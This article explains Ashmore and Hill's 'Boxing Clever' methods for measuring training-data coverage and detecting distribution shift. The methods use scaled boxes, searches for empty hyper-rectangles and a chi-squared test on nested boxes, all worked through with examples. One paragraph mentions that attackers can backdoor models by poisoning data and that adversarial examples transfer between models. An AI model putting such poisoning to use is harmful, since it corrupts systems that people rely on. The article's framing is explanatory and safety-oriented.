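# Ashmore and Hill's "Boxing Clever": measuring what training data covers and detecting distribution shift

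## What the paper set out to do, and how it represents data

*"Boxing Clever"* is a 2018 paper by Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill on how to examine the data a machine learning model learns from. Engineers collect examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit them, so the engineers don't write out the model's rules themselves. Ashmore and Hill offer ways to find where in the range of possible inputs the examples are dense, sparse or absent, and to check whether the inputs the model receives in service still resemble them. They use boxes throughout, where a box is a lower and an upper limit on each number that goes into the model.

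In early 2019 Ashmore was a Fellow of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and a Programme Fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. Dstl, an executive agency sponsored by the Ministry of Defence, provides science and technology for defence and security.

The paper opened the first session of WAISE, the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018. WAISE was one of five workshops held the day before SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. Its call for papers, *First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2018), listed distributional shift among its topics. According to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018), the five workshops together accepted 49 of 73 regular papers, against 20 of 63 at the main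 conference, and encouraged work in progress. In keeping with this, "Boxing Clever" sets out several methods and demonstrates each briefly, without fully evaluating any of them.

### Why a safety argument has to look at the data

Ashmore and Hill expect any assurance argument about a machine learning algorithm to deal explicitly with its training data. An assurance argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property such as acceptable safety. Their main reason, which they give in only a clause, is that training data encodes the requirements the algorithm should satisfy. Banks and Ashmore explained what this means the following year in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019).

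In conventional safety-related software, engineers start from what the whole system must do and refine it in stages. High-level requirements state what the design needs. Low-level requirements specify how to implement it, often in pseudo-code or mathematical formulae, leaving the programmer little room for interpretation.

In a blog post for the University of York, *The importance of intent* (2019), Ashmore illustrates the labour involved with the requirement that an aircraft's thrust reversers should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. An engineer can't code "on the ground" directly, but might fit a weight-on-wheels switch to each of the two main undercarriage struts and treat the aircraft as on the ground when both give a signal. A damaged switch would defeat that rule, so the engineer also accepts a signal from only one switch if the associated wheel is turning above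 some threshold speed. The improved rule can still give the wrong answer in a crosswind on a wet runway, because the aircraft may land banked, with its weight on one strut, and the wheel on that strut may aquaplane instead of turning.

A machine learning team skips this refinement. Banks and Ashmore imagine a neural network on a medium-size uncrewed aircraft that takes in vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height and airspeed, and sorts the aircraft's state into one of four classes: in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The high-level requirement is a sentence that names those inputs and outputs. The only more detailed material a reviewer can read is the recordings of landings, so Banks and Ashmore treat the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. If the recordings include no banked landing on a wet runway, nobody has specified what the network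 should do with one. No requirements document will show this gap, so someone has to find it in the data.

Banks and Ashmore assess what engineers lose by this using five principles of software safety that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly distilled from existing standards in 2013. Engineers can still identify safety requirements for the whole system and match their confidence in the software to the risk it carries. The other three principles become harder to follow, to varying degrees. These are to preserve the intent of the requirements through each stage of refinement, to demonstrate that the finished software satisfies them, and to identify hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces.

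Training data is only partly like requirements, though. A low-level requirement covers every input that meets its condition, while a training sample covers a single point. As Banks and Ashmore acknowledge, what the model does between points also depends on the learning algorithm and the model's structure. Studying the data can therefore reveal that a case is missing, but establishing that the model has learned the cases that are there requires testing the model.

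Ashmore and Hill also give reasons from security research for examining data. An attacker who makes small changes to a data set can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, can transfer between networks trained on the same data, and may even be a natural consequence of input domains with very many dimensions. Ashmore and Hill do not test whether their own techniques would catch a backdoor or an adversarial example.

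Ashmore and Hill also required their techniques to be simple and to run without specialist hardware. These requirements shaped the methods throughout the paper, including the use of boxes, and Ashmore and Hill accept some inaccuracy in return.

### Samples, features and scaling

A sample is one item of data, written as a list of d numbers called features. In the landing example, each sample has four features (d = 4). The training data set, which Ashmore and Hill call T, contains n samples. The input domain is all the combinations of feature values that the model can accept. It is far larger than the set of combinations in T and includes some that may never occur, such as a high airspeed at zero height with no acceleration.

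Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in operation and the data it was trained on. Ashmore and Hill monitor covariate shift, which is distribution shift in the inputs. It would occur if the landing network was trained on summer flights and was then used through a winter of crosswinds, because its inputs would follow a different pattern. A monitor that watches only the inputs cannot detect a change in what the labels mean. For example, if the operator decides that "landed" should now mean that the aircraft has come to a complete stop, the same readings need a different label, but the inputs look exactly as they did before.

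Raw features come in different units, and a box that spans 0.2 of a metre in one direction and 0.2 of a knot in another has no useful meaning. Ashmore and Hill therefore rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. For each feature they find the smallest and the largest value in the training data, and convert each original value o into a scaled value s:

s = (o − min) / (max − min)

If the heights in a training set run from 20 to 520 metres, a reading of 145 metres becomes (145 − 20) / (520 − 20) = 125 / 500 = 0.25. Once every feature is scaled this way, the training set lies inside the unit hypercube, the d-dimensional box from 0 to 1 in every feature (a square for two features, a cube for three). Operational inputs are scaled with the training set's minimum and maximum, so a later reading of 570 metres becomes 1.1, which is outside the box. A feature that never varies in the training data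 must be removed, because its maximum equals its minimum and the formula would divide by zero.

Ashmore and Hill describe the scaling as a convenience that loses no generality. That is true for any single box, because its limits can be rescaled along with the data, but not for the equal-sided boxes they later use to measure how densely samples lie, because the scaling formula depends entirely on the two most extreme values of each feature. If the heights above included one faulty reading of 5,020 metres, the reading of 145 metres would scale to 125 / 5,000 = 0.025, and every genuine height would fall between 0 and 0.1. A box 0.2 wide, which previously spanned 100 metres, could then contain every genuine reading. Anyone applying the method should therefore check each feature's extremes before scaling.

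### The axis-aligned box

An axis-aligned box is a region set by a lower and an upper bound on each feature, so its sides are parallel to the axes. Ashmore and Hill write the bounds for feature j as lo_j and hi_j, and a sample s lies in the box if lo_j < s_j < hi_j for every feature from 1 to d.

Checking whether a sample lies in a box takes at most 2d comparisons for d features, one against the lower bound and one against the upper bound of each. It often takes fewer, because the check can stop at the first failure. Suppose a box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first feature and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. The sample (0.25, 0.5) passes both comparisons for the first feature. For the second, it passes the lower comparison, since 0.1 < 0.5, but fails the upper one, since 0.5 is not less than 0.5, so it lies outside the box.

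The inequalities in that last comparison are strict, so a sample exactly on a boundary does not count as inside. Ashmore and Hill write that their scaling puts all samples strictly within the unit hypercube, but their formula sends the largest value of each feature to exactly 1 and the smallest to exactly 0. Every face of the hypercube therefore has at least one training sample on it, and the strict test counts those samples as outside. This hardly matters in a large data set with few samples at the extremes, but it matters a great deal when many samples take an extreme value in some feature.

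Ashmore and Hill also describe using boxes to judge closeness as consistent with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two samples feature by feature, but the match is loose. A box with equal sides centred on a point collects samples by their largest difference from that point in any single feature, a measure called Chebyshev distance. For example, a box centred on (0.5, 0.5) that runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in both features contains the sample (0.68, 0.68), at a Manhattan distance of 0.36 from the centre, but not (0.75, 0.5), at a Manhattan distance of only 0.25. A box can therefore include a sample that differs moderately in many features and exclude one that differs more in just one. This doesn't break any of the procedures, but a reader who takes "close" in the Manhattan sense will misjudge which samples a box collects.

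### The three data sets

Ashmore and Hill try their techniques on three public data sets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository. The sample counts below are the repository's totals.

| Data set | Features in the paper | Classes | Samples | Most comparisons per box check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 150 | 8 |
| Pen Digits | 16 | 10 | 10,992 | 32 |
| Cover Type | 10 of 54 | 7 | 581,012 | 20 |

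Even for the largest of them, checking every sample against one box takes at most 11.6 million comparisons, which an ordinary laptop can do easily.

The Iris dataset contains sepal and petal measurements, in centimetres, for 50 flowers from each of three types of iris. The UCI Machine Learning Repository calls it "an exceedingly simple domain". It also warns that its copy differs from R. A. Fisher's original article in three values across two samples.

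Pen Digits is a set of handwritten digits. As the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Pen-Based Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (1998) explains, 44 people wrote digits with a stylus on a tablet that recorded the pen's position every 100 milliseconds. The creators, Alpaydin and Alimoglu, rescaled each digit to remove differences in size and position, then reduced the pen's path to eight points equally spaced along its length. Each point has an x and a y coordinate between 0 and 100, which gives the sixteen features. They also tried twelve and sixteen points and found that eight gave the best balance of accuracy and complexity. Thirty of the writers supplied the 7,494 training samples, and the other fourteen supplied the 3,498 test samples, so the test uses unfamiliar handwriting.

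Each sample in the Cover Type dataset describes a 30-metre-square cell of forest land in northern Colorado, and the task is to predict which of seven kinds of forest cover grows there. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Covertype* (1998) lists ten numerical features: elevation, slope, aspect (the compass direction that the slope faces), horizontal and vertical distance to water, distance to a road, distance to the ignition points of past wildfires, and an index of hill shade at three times of day. The other 44 features are 0-or-1 flags, four for wilderness areas and forty for soil types. Ashmore and Hill drop the flags, so two cells with the same terrain but different soils look identical in their version, and a soil type that the data hardly covers would go undetected.

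### What the authors leave out

Ashmore and Hill leave out the soil types because of their first restriction. To simplify the discussion, they consider only features with continuous numerical values. Flags would also fit badly with the strict definition of a box. A flag is always 0 or 1, so every sample would lie on a face of the unit hypercube and none would count as inside it.

Ashmore and Hill also state that the techniques implicitly assume no connection between features. A box limits each feature separately, so it cannot capture a relationship between two of them. If two features are always roughly equal, the samples lie along the diagonal of a square, and the smallest box that holds them all is nearly the whole square, most of it empty. They give images as the case where the assumption fails, but it is already questionable in their own examples. Consecutive points in Pen Digits belong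 to a single pen stroke, and hill shade in Cover Type depends on slope and aspect.

Aspect is an angle, which raises a further difficulty that the paper does not discuss. Slopes that face 1 degree and 359 degrees point in almost the same direction, but scaling the range from 0 to 360 down to 0 to 1 puts them at about 0.003 and 0.997, at opposite ends of the hypercube. An engineer could avoid this by replacing the angle with its sine and cosine before scaling, which adds one feature.

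Size is the other limit. Ashmore and Hill describe the three data sets as comparable with others in their own work but notably smaller, in both samples and features, than many in modern applications. They regard more samples as the easier problem because the computations split readily across many processors, though that may require the specialist hardware they set out to avoid. More features are harder to handle because, in an image for example, a limit on the brightness of one pixel has little to do with what the picture shows. Moving a handwritten 7 one pixel to the left changes many of the features, but the digit stays the same. Checking the boxes would still take very little computation, since a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and needs at most 1,568 comparisons per check. Ashmore and Hill also warn that geometric methods of this kind may become less informative in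 very high dimensions.

For large sets of images, Ashmore and Hill suggest first representing each picture as a short list of numbers, with far fewer dimensions than the original, and then applying the boxes to that representation. They leave this to future work. Any gap an engineer found would be a gap in the representation, and someone would still have to work out which pictures, if any, belong in it.

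## How to find dense, sparse and empty parts of a training set

Engineers usually collect samples by recording some process in the world, so most samples fall in the parts of the input domain where that process spends most of its time. For instance, a recorder that logs the landing network's inputs every second would collect hours of cruising for each minute of touchdown. Ashmore and Hill therefore count how many samples surround each sample, then search for large boxes that contain no samples.

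### Counting the neighbours of each sample

The count depends on the size of the box, so Ashmore and Hill tie the size to what evenly spread data would give. Suppose n samples lie uniformly across the unit hypercube. A box with sides of length l has volume l^d, so on average it contains n × l^d samples. Setting this equal to a chosen number x and solving for l gives:

l = (x / n)^(1/d)

For Iris, with 150 samples and four features, a box that should contain one sample has sides of (1/150)^(1/4), or about 0.29. A box that should contain ten has sides of (10/150)^(1/4), or about 0.51. The same formula gives these lengths for the other data sets, using the repository's sample totals:

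| Data set | Samples | Features | Side for 1 expected sample | Side for 10 expected samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Cover Type | 581,012 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Pen Digits | 10,992 | 16 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Ashmore and Hill next centre a box on each sample and count the samples inside it. Near the edge of the hypercube, part of the box would stick out into space where no training sample can lie, and the count would be too low. They correct for this by sliding the box back inside before counting. For example, if an Iris sample has a value of 0.1 in some feature, a box 0.51 wide would run from −0.155 to 0.355, so they move it to run from 0 to 0.51. The sample is still in the box but no longer at its centre.

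Using one box per sample takes a lot of computation for a large data set. Cover Type would need up to 6.8 trillion comparisons, so Ashmore and Hill use 100,000 randomly chosen samples instead of the full set.

In all three data sets, Ashmore and Hill find many more samples per box than uniform data would give, and the excess grows with the size of the data set. A little of the excess comes from the method, because each box is built around a sample and so starts with a count of one. Even uniform data would average about two samples in a box meant to hold one, and about eleven in a box meant to hold ten.

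Ashmore and Hill measure how unevenly samples are spread across boxes by dividing the 99th percentile of the counts by the 1st percentile. If 1% of boxes contain three samples or fewer and 1% contain 240 or more, the ratio is 240 / 3 = 80. They suggest that a ratio under 100 may be reasonable and one over 1,000 may need special justification. Uneven sampling is often deliberate, since some experimental designs concentrate on the more interesting parts of the input domain, but Ashmore and Hill want engineers to explain extreme differences.

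These thresholds come from Ashmore and Hill's own experience, and they say there are no hard and fast rules. They do not test whether models trained on data with a ratio over 1,000 perform worse. The size of the data set also limits the ratio. Every Iris box contains between 1 and 150 samples, so the ratio for Iris cannot exceed 150, however badly the samples are spread.

### Outliers and typical samples

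Ashmore and Hill call a sample an outlier if no other sample is in its box. They give three reasons to look at outliers: domain experts learn from them, they can disproportionately affect the trained model, and they can reveal mistakes in collecting or preparing the data.

This definition of an outlier depends heavily on the box size. In uniform random data, about 37% of samples would have no neighbour in a box sized to hold one sample on average, so being an outlier would mean very little. With a box sized for ten, the figure drops to roughly one in 22,000, so the larger box is better for finding outliers.

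The neighbour counts are easy to check on Pen Digits, because anyone can judge a drawing of a digit. Ashmore and Hill plot the samples with the fewest and the most neighbours. The first is an odd shape that could be a 6 or perhaps an 8, but isn't written in the usual way for either. The second is an ordinary 2. They also count neighbours within each class to find the most typical and most unusual example of each digit. An unusual 2 that resembles many 3s might not stand out in the full data set, but it would among the other 2s.

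### Searching for empty boxes

Ashmore and Hill find empty regions by searching for empty hyper-rectangles (EHRs), which are axis-aligned boxes that contain no training samples. They need this search because counting around samples cannot find a region that has none. Any data set has a vast number of EHRs, most too small to matter, so the aim is to find large ones. An exhaustive search soon becomes impractical, because the number of boxes to check can grow in proportion to n^(d−1), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions.

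Ashmore and Hill use a random search from Lemley, Jagodzinski and Andonie (2017), in *Big Holes in Big Data*. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, list the distinct values in the training data in order.
2. Pick a random point in the unit hypercube. In each feature, find the nearest listed value on either side of the point, and use these values as the bounds of a first box. This box must be empty, because no sample has a value between two neighbours in a list.
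3. Move all the sides outward together. Stop a side when it reaches the edge of the hypercube or a sample that would otherwise enter the box, and keep moving the rest.
4. When no side can move, record the box and its volume, then start again from a new random point.

Take six samples with two features: A (0, 0.6), B (0.4, 1), C (0.3, 0.2), D (0.8, 0), E (1, 0.5) and F (0.7, 0.8). Suppose the random point is (0.6, 0.3). In the first feature it lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and in the second between 0.2 and 0.5. Moving each free side by 0.1 at a time gives:

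| Step | First feature | Second feature | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Left side, at C |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.7 | Bottom, at the edge of the square |
| 3 | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | Right side, at the edge; top, at F |

The final box has an area of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A lies to its left, B lies above it, and C, D, E and F lie on its sides, so none of the six is strictly inside. A different starting point, (0.5, 0.55), gives a box running from 0 to 1 in the first feature and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second, with an area of 0.60. The search needs many runs because a single run can miss the largest gap.

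Ashmore and Hill offer two ways to decide when to stop searching. An engineer can fix the number of runs in advance, or set a minimum number and then stop once the last r runs have found no larger box. Lemley and colleagues use a version of the second rule, but their printed pseudocode has "greater than" where it should have "less than". The loop continues only while a counter that starts at zero is greater than the stopping value, so it would never begin.

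The random search does well because a random point is more likely to land in a large gap than in a small one. On Iris and three other public data sets, Lemley and colleagues' search found the same largest box as an exact algorithm, and on Iris it took 0.077 seconds instead of 3.845. They also ran the search 100 times on 39 measurements of 5,522 protein structures. Every run found the same largest box, which filled 43.75% of the hypercube, after considering between 117 and 12,183 boxes. The search may still miss the largest box in other data. These experiments expanded the boxes one feature at a time or by random amounts, whereas Ashmore and Hill expand all the sides together, which tends to favour boxes of similar width in each feature.

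### Missing data or an impossible combination

The largest empty box that Ashmore and Hill report for Iris runs from 0 to 1 in the first two features, from 0.15 to 1 in the third (petal length) and from 0 to 0.38 in the fourth (petal width). Its volume is 1 × 1 × 0.85 × 0.38 = 0.323, or about 32% of the hypercube. The box covers flowers with petals longer than about 1.9 cm but narrower than about 1.0 cm. The largest box they found for Cover Type also fills more than a quarter of its hypercube.

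Even well-collected data leaves some empty space. In *Larger empty axis-parallel boxes*, Yu and Sun show that when n is large, any n points in a square leave an empty box with an area of at least about 1.5/n. Lemley and colleagues ignore boxes with a volume below 1/n, which is 0.67% for Iris. The Iris gap is almost 50 times that threshold, so it needs an explanation.

A large gap may exist because nobody collected the data or because the combination of values doesn't occur. Lemley and colleagues consider both kinds of gap valuable, provided that nobody already knew the combination was impossible. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data*, give the example of people with high incomes but few years of work experience, who are rare in life and not just in the data. They point out that a model's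 predictions may be unreliable in sparse or empty regions.

A box may be empty because such inputs don't exist or because nobody collected them, and the samples can't show which. Someone who knows the subject has to decide. A botanist could say whether any of the three types of iris grows petals 4 centimetres long and half a centimetre wide. If one does, the team needs to collect more flowers or restrict how people use the model. If none does, the team can record the gap as a known limit on the inputs. The gap may still matter, depending on how the model is used, because a fourth type of iris or a measuring error could produce that measurement.

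### Boxes that contain a single class

When the samples have class labels, the same search can find single-class regions, which are boxes whose training samples all have the same label. Ashmore and Hill choose a class, such as the digit 6, and temporarily remove all its samples. They then search for an empty box among the remaining samples, starting from one of the 6s instead of a random point. The resulting box contains at least that 6, and it contains no other digits because it was empty without the 6s.

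Such a box can stretch far beyond the 6s into space that has no samples, and the boxes for different digits can overlap there. Ashmore and Hill therefore trim the box by moving its bounds for each feature to the lowest and highest values among the samples inside it. If the 6s in a box run from 0.31 to 0.58 in some feature, the trimmed box does too. Trimming removes some of the overlap between classes, though not necessarily all of it.

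For Pen Digits, Ashmore and Hill find one box that contains over 34% of all the 5s and another that contains over 57% of all the 6s. Each fills less than 0.5% of the hypercube. They conclude that nobody would be likely to explore either region in detail without this kind of analysis. The concern is fair for test inputs spread evenly over the input domain, since fewer than one in 200 would land in each box. It matters less for tests that use real handwriting, because more than half of the 6s would probably fall in the second box. The boxes may also be wide. With 16 features, a box that spans 72% of every axis fills only about 0.5% of the volume.

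A tester can generate new inputs inside a single-class region and run the model on them. If the region's training examples are all 6s and the model labels many of the new inputs as something else, Ashmore and Hill say this should raise concerns. It does not prove that the model is wrong, because the region is only known to exclude other digits from the training data, and some of the generated inputs may not look like any digit. The tester should view a few of these inputs as images before concluding that the model is at fault.

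### Samples on the boundary

In Pen Digits, the largest empty hyper-rectangle (EHR) is the whole interior of the unit hypercube, because a sample on the boundary of a box doesn't count as inside it. Every sample lies on the hypercube's boundary because the handwriting was rescaled to make each digit fill its frame. Each sample therefore has at least one x coordinate of 0 and one of 100, and the same is true of y.

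Ashmore and Hill call this result reassuring but not especially interesting. To avoid it, they use only the first and last points of each digit, which leaves four features. The search then finds two rectangles such that no digit starts in one and ends in the other.

Under Ashmore and Hill's printed definition, a box contains only the samples strictly inside it. Every box stays within the hypercube, and every Pen Digits sample has some feature at exactly 0 or 1, so no sample could be strictly inside any box. All the density counts would be zero, every sample would be an outlier, and the percentile ratio would be zero divided by zero. Ashmore and Hill do not discuss this problem, but they report counts for Pen Digits well above the uniform expectation and a region that contains 57% of the 6s. Their calculations must have treated samples on the boundary differently from the printed definition.

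The density counts should therefore include samples on the bounds, using lo_j ≤ s_j ≤ hi_j. So should counts of samples in a trimmed single-class region, because trimming puts both bounds of every feature exactly on a sample. The search for empty boxes needs a different rule, because it pushes each side out until it touches something. A sensible one is to allow samples on a side that lies within the hypercube, but to count them as inside the box when that side is a face of the hypercube. In the example with six samples, D and E would then be inside the box with an area of 0.56, so the search would have to stop short of them.

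This does not fix the search on the full Pen Digits data, though. A box from 0.01 to 0.99 in every feature contains no digits under any rule, and it fills 0.98^16, or about 72%, of the hypercube. That space is empty because the rescaling made those combinations of values impossible. An engineer can spot the problem before starting the search by counting the samples that have a feature at exactly 0 or 1.

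### Many features, and related features

As the number of features grows, a box has to be wider to contain the same number of samples. With a million samples and 1,000 features, a box that should contain ten samples has to span (10 / 1,000,000)^(1/1,000), or about 98.9%, of every axis.

A box that wide no longer contains only samples that are close to each other. It leaves out only a strip about 0.011 wide in each feature, so another sample is excluded only if it has an extreme value in at least one feature. Two samples could differ greatly in hundreds of features and still share a box. Shrinking the box doesn't help, because even a side length of 0.9 gives an expected count so small that almost every sample would be an outlier.

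The problem arises with far fewer than 1,000 features. Once the sides are longer than 0.5, every box contains the centre of the hypercube, wherever its sample lies. Iris and Pen Digits both pass this length when each box is sized to expect ten samples. Keeping the sides at 0.5 with d features would require 10 × 2^d samples, which is 160 for four features, about 655,000 for 16 and more than 10 billion for 30.

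These figures assume that the features vary independently, and related features distort the counts further. *RanBox* (Dorigo, 2021) gives the example of a billion events with nine features, and a box that spans a tenth of each feature's range. If the events are spread uniformly, the box should contain one event. If all nine features are copies of the same feature, it contains a tenth of the events, or 100 million. A high density count can therefore mean that features are related, rather than that the team has collected too many samples of one kind.

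Correlated features also create gaps. If two features are always equal, no sample can fall in the box where the first is above 0.5 and the second is below 0.5, which covers 25% of the unit square. Petal length and petal width rise together in Iris, so a gap of about 32% is not surprising. An engineer who finds a large EHR should first check whether the features that bound it are correlated.

For data with many features, another approach is to look at a few features at a time. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak, Kacker and colleagues use a method from software testing to measure how many combinations of input values appear in the data. If an engineer divides each of 1,000 features into four ranges and checks every pair of features, there are 499,500 pairs with 16 combinations each. A computer can easily check these roughly 8 million combinations.

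Kuhn and colleagues describe two sets of satellite images, with the task of telling whether an image contained an aircraft. A model trained on the larger set of 21,151 images lost accuracy on the smaller set of 10,849, but a model trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger one. They report that measuring which feature combinations appeared in one set but not the other could have predicted this. Checking pairs of features avoids very wide boxes, but it misses gaps that appear only when three or more features are combined.

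## How to check whether operational inputs have drifted

Ashmore and Hill use boxes to compare a deployed model's inputs with its training data. They scale the inputs as before, then check them individually and in batches. Neither kind of check needs labels, which helps because the correct answer for an operational input often arrives late or not at all.

### Checking single inputs

Ashmore and Hill treat an input as a possible sign of distribution shift if it falls outside the unit hypercube or inside a large empty hyper-rectangle (EHR). They advise some leeway, because an input just past either boundary is unlikely to mean much. They don't say how much leeway to allow.

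The hypercube check needs leeway because some perfectly ordinary inputs fail it. Suppose a continuous feature has n training values, and one new value arrives from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). It falls below all the others with the same probability, so it stays within the training range with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the d features are independent, the probability that a new sample falls outside the range of at least one feature is:

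1 − ((n − 1) / (n + 1))^d

For 150 samples and four features, as in Iris, this is 1 − (149/151)^4, so the check would flag about 5% of inputs even if nothing had changed. Related features can lower the rate, but not below the 1.3% for a single feature. With a training set the size of Cover Type and ten independent features, the rate drops to about 1 in 29,000.

For Pen Digits, the hypercube check never flags anything, however strange a new digit looks, because the rescaling makes every digit fill its frame.

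The EHR check needs leeway for a different reason. The sides of an EHR usually touch training samples, so an input that differs very slightly from one of those samples can fall just inside the EHR.

One way to provide leeway is to widen the hypercube by a fixed margin and move each EHR side that rests on a sample inward by the same margin. In the earlier example of heights from 20 to 520 metres, a margin of 0.05 would let through a reading of 530 metres, which scales to 1.02, but not the reading of 570 metres. An engineer can choose the margin by holding back some training data, building the boxes from the rest, and seeing how many held-back samples each margin would flag.

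### Checking a batch with nested boxes

A batch of inputs can shift without any single input looking unusual. To detect this, Ashmore and Hill build a series of boxes, one inside another, and compare how the training data and the operational inputs spread across them:

1. Choose a starting point. Ashmore and Hill call the choice essentially arbitrary, but report good results from densely sampled parts of the input domain.
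2. Grow a box from that point by the same amount in every direction until it holds about 20% of the training samples. If a side reaches the edge of the hypercube, stop that side and keep moving the rest.
3. Keep growing the box, and record its bounds when it holds about 40%, 60% and 80%.
4. Count the training samples and the operational inputs in each ring. The smallest box is the first ring, and each later ring is the space between one box and the next. Everything outside the largest box makes up a fifth ring.
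5. Compare the two sets of counts with a chi-squared test, which measures whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

An engineer can find all four boxes by sorting the training samples once, by each sample's largest difference from the starting point in any one feature. This difference is how far the box must extend in each direction to include the sample. For example, (0.55, 0.3) differs from a starting point of (0.4, 0.5) by 0.15 and 0.2, so it enters when the box extends 0.2 in each direction. The values 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the sorted list give how far each of the four boxes extends. Operational inputs outside the hypercube belong in the fifth ring.

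The following example uses invented numbers. A training set has 1,000 samples, with 200 in each ring, and a batch has 200 operational inputs:

| Ring | Training samples | Operational inputs | Expected operational inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box | 200 | 30 | 38.3 |
| Second | 200 | 30 | 38.3 |
| Third | 200 | 35 | 39.2 |
| Fourth | 200 | 45 | 40.8 |
| Outside the largest box | 200 | 60 | 43.3 |

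The expected counts assume that both sets follow the same distribution. The smallest box holds 230 of the 1,200 items, and operational inputs make up one sixth of all items, so the box's expected counts are 230 / 6 = 38.3 operational inputs and 191.7 training samples. For each of the ten observed counts, the engineer subtracts the expected count, squares the difference and divides by the expected count. The ten results add up to about 13.1.

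With five rings, the test has four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of rings. The statistic must exceed 9.49 to be significant at the 5% level and 13.28 at the 1% level. This batch therefore shows a significant shift at the 5% level but falls just short of significance at the 1% level.

Ashmore and Hill describe counting the inputs that lie in each box but not in the next smaller one. They do not mention inputs outside the largest box, but the test should include these as a fifth ring. In this example, most of the evidence for the shift is in the 60 inputs in that ring. Without them, the statistic falls to about 3.6, well below the 7.81 needed for significance at the 5% level with four rings, and the test would miss the shift.

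The test gives a p-value, here about 0.011, which means that if both sets came from the same distribution, a statistic of 13.1 or more would occur about 1.1% of the time. Ashmore and Hill are wrong to write that the test can determine the probability that the two distributions are different, because that probability also depends on how common shifts are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 batches have shifted, and the test detects 80 of them at the 5% level. It would also raise about 495 false alarms among the other 9,900, so only about 14% of its alarms would be real.

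### The paper's evidence

Ashmore and Hill tried the method on Iris, Pen Digits and Cover Type with three kinds of artificial test set. The results did not routinely indicate a shift when they drew whole samples at random from the training data, but did when they drew each feature's value separately from that data or chose the values at random.

Drawing the values separately is the more informative experiment. It leaves the distribution of each feature roughly unchanged but breaks the links between features, so a sample might combine one iris's petal length with another's petal width. A monitor that examined one feature at a time would miss this change, but the boxes detected it.

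The experiment with whole samples is weaker evidence about false alarms, because a sample copied from the training data can never fall outside the hypercube or inside an EHR, while a new flower could do either. Ashmore and Hill give no detection rates or batch sizes, and they acknowledge that the tests are extremely simple. They also do not test whether a model makes more mistakes on the inputs that the method flags.

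### Shifts that the boxes miss

The batch test reduces each input to its largest difference from the starting point and records only which of five ranges that number falls in, so it cannot detect a shift that leaves the five counts unchanged. If the largest box extends 0.3 from the starting point, an input 0.31 away counts the same as one 0.6 away. The outermost fifth of the inputs could therefore move much further out without changing the result.

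The test also misses changes that move inputs to the opposite side of the starting point at the same distance. For example, if airspeeds were usually 10 knots above the starting point's value and are now usually 10 knots below it, every input stays in the same ring. A second set of boxes around a different starting point would probably reveal the change, but testing it too would add another chance of a false alarm.

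Weak changes in how features relate are hard to detect too. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) drew 50,000 samples with two unrelated features and another 50,000 in which their correlation was 0.2. Separate tests on each feature found no difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. Nested boxes centred on the average would do little better, since the share of samples within one standard deviation of the average in both features would rise only from 46.6% to about 47.1%. In Ashmore and Hill's experiment, drawing values separately broke much stronger relationships between features.

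The boxes also miss changes in what the labels mean, such as the new definition of "landed" in the earlier example. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this limit with lending data. When the labels changed but the features did not, every label-free monitoring measure stayed exactly the same.

### False alarms

With enough data, the batch test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose the operational inputs split 21%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 19% across the rings. With 200 inputs and 1,000 training samples, the statistic is about 0.17, which is far from significant. With 100,000 inputs and a million training samples, the same percentages give about 91, which is highly significant. An engineer should look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

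Repeated testing causes further false alarms. A team that tests a new batch every day at the 5% level has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, but this also makes the tests miss more real shifts. For 30 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 30, or about 0.0017, and the batch in the example would no longer count as a shift.

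The chi-squared test also assumes that the inputs are independent. The landing network's recorder could collect 200 readings from a single approach, and they would resemble each other far more than 200 readings from different flights. The test could then indicate a shift just because the batch covers one flight. Sampling one reading from each of many flights would avoid this but would delay any warning.

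### Later ways to detect shift

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, report detection rates, which "Boxing Clever" does not, though their rates are for other methods and for images. They altered two sets of small images, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. Their best method overall ran the images through a classifier and compared the probabilities it gave to each class. It detected 51% of the shifts when given 200 images and 79% when given 10,000.

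They also tried keeping only the classifier's predicted class for each image and running a chi-squared test on the class counts. This detected 22% of shifts with 200 images and 57% with 10,000. Replacing detailed numbers with a few categories can evidently make a test much less sensitive. Ashmore and Hill accept a similar loss of sensitivity when they reduce each input to a ring, and suggest that their quick test could prompt a slower, more detailed one.

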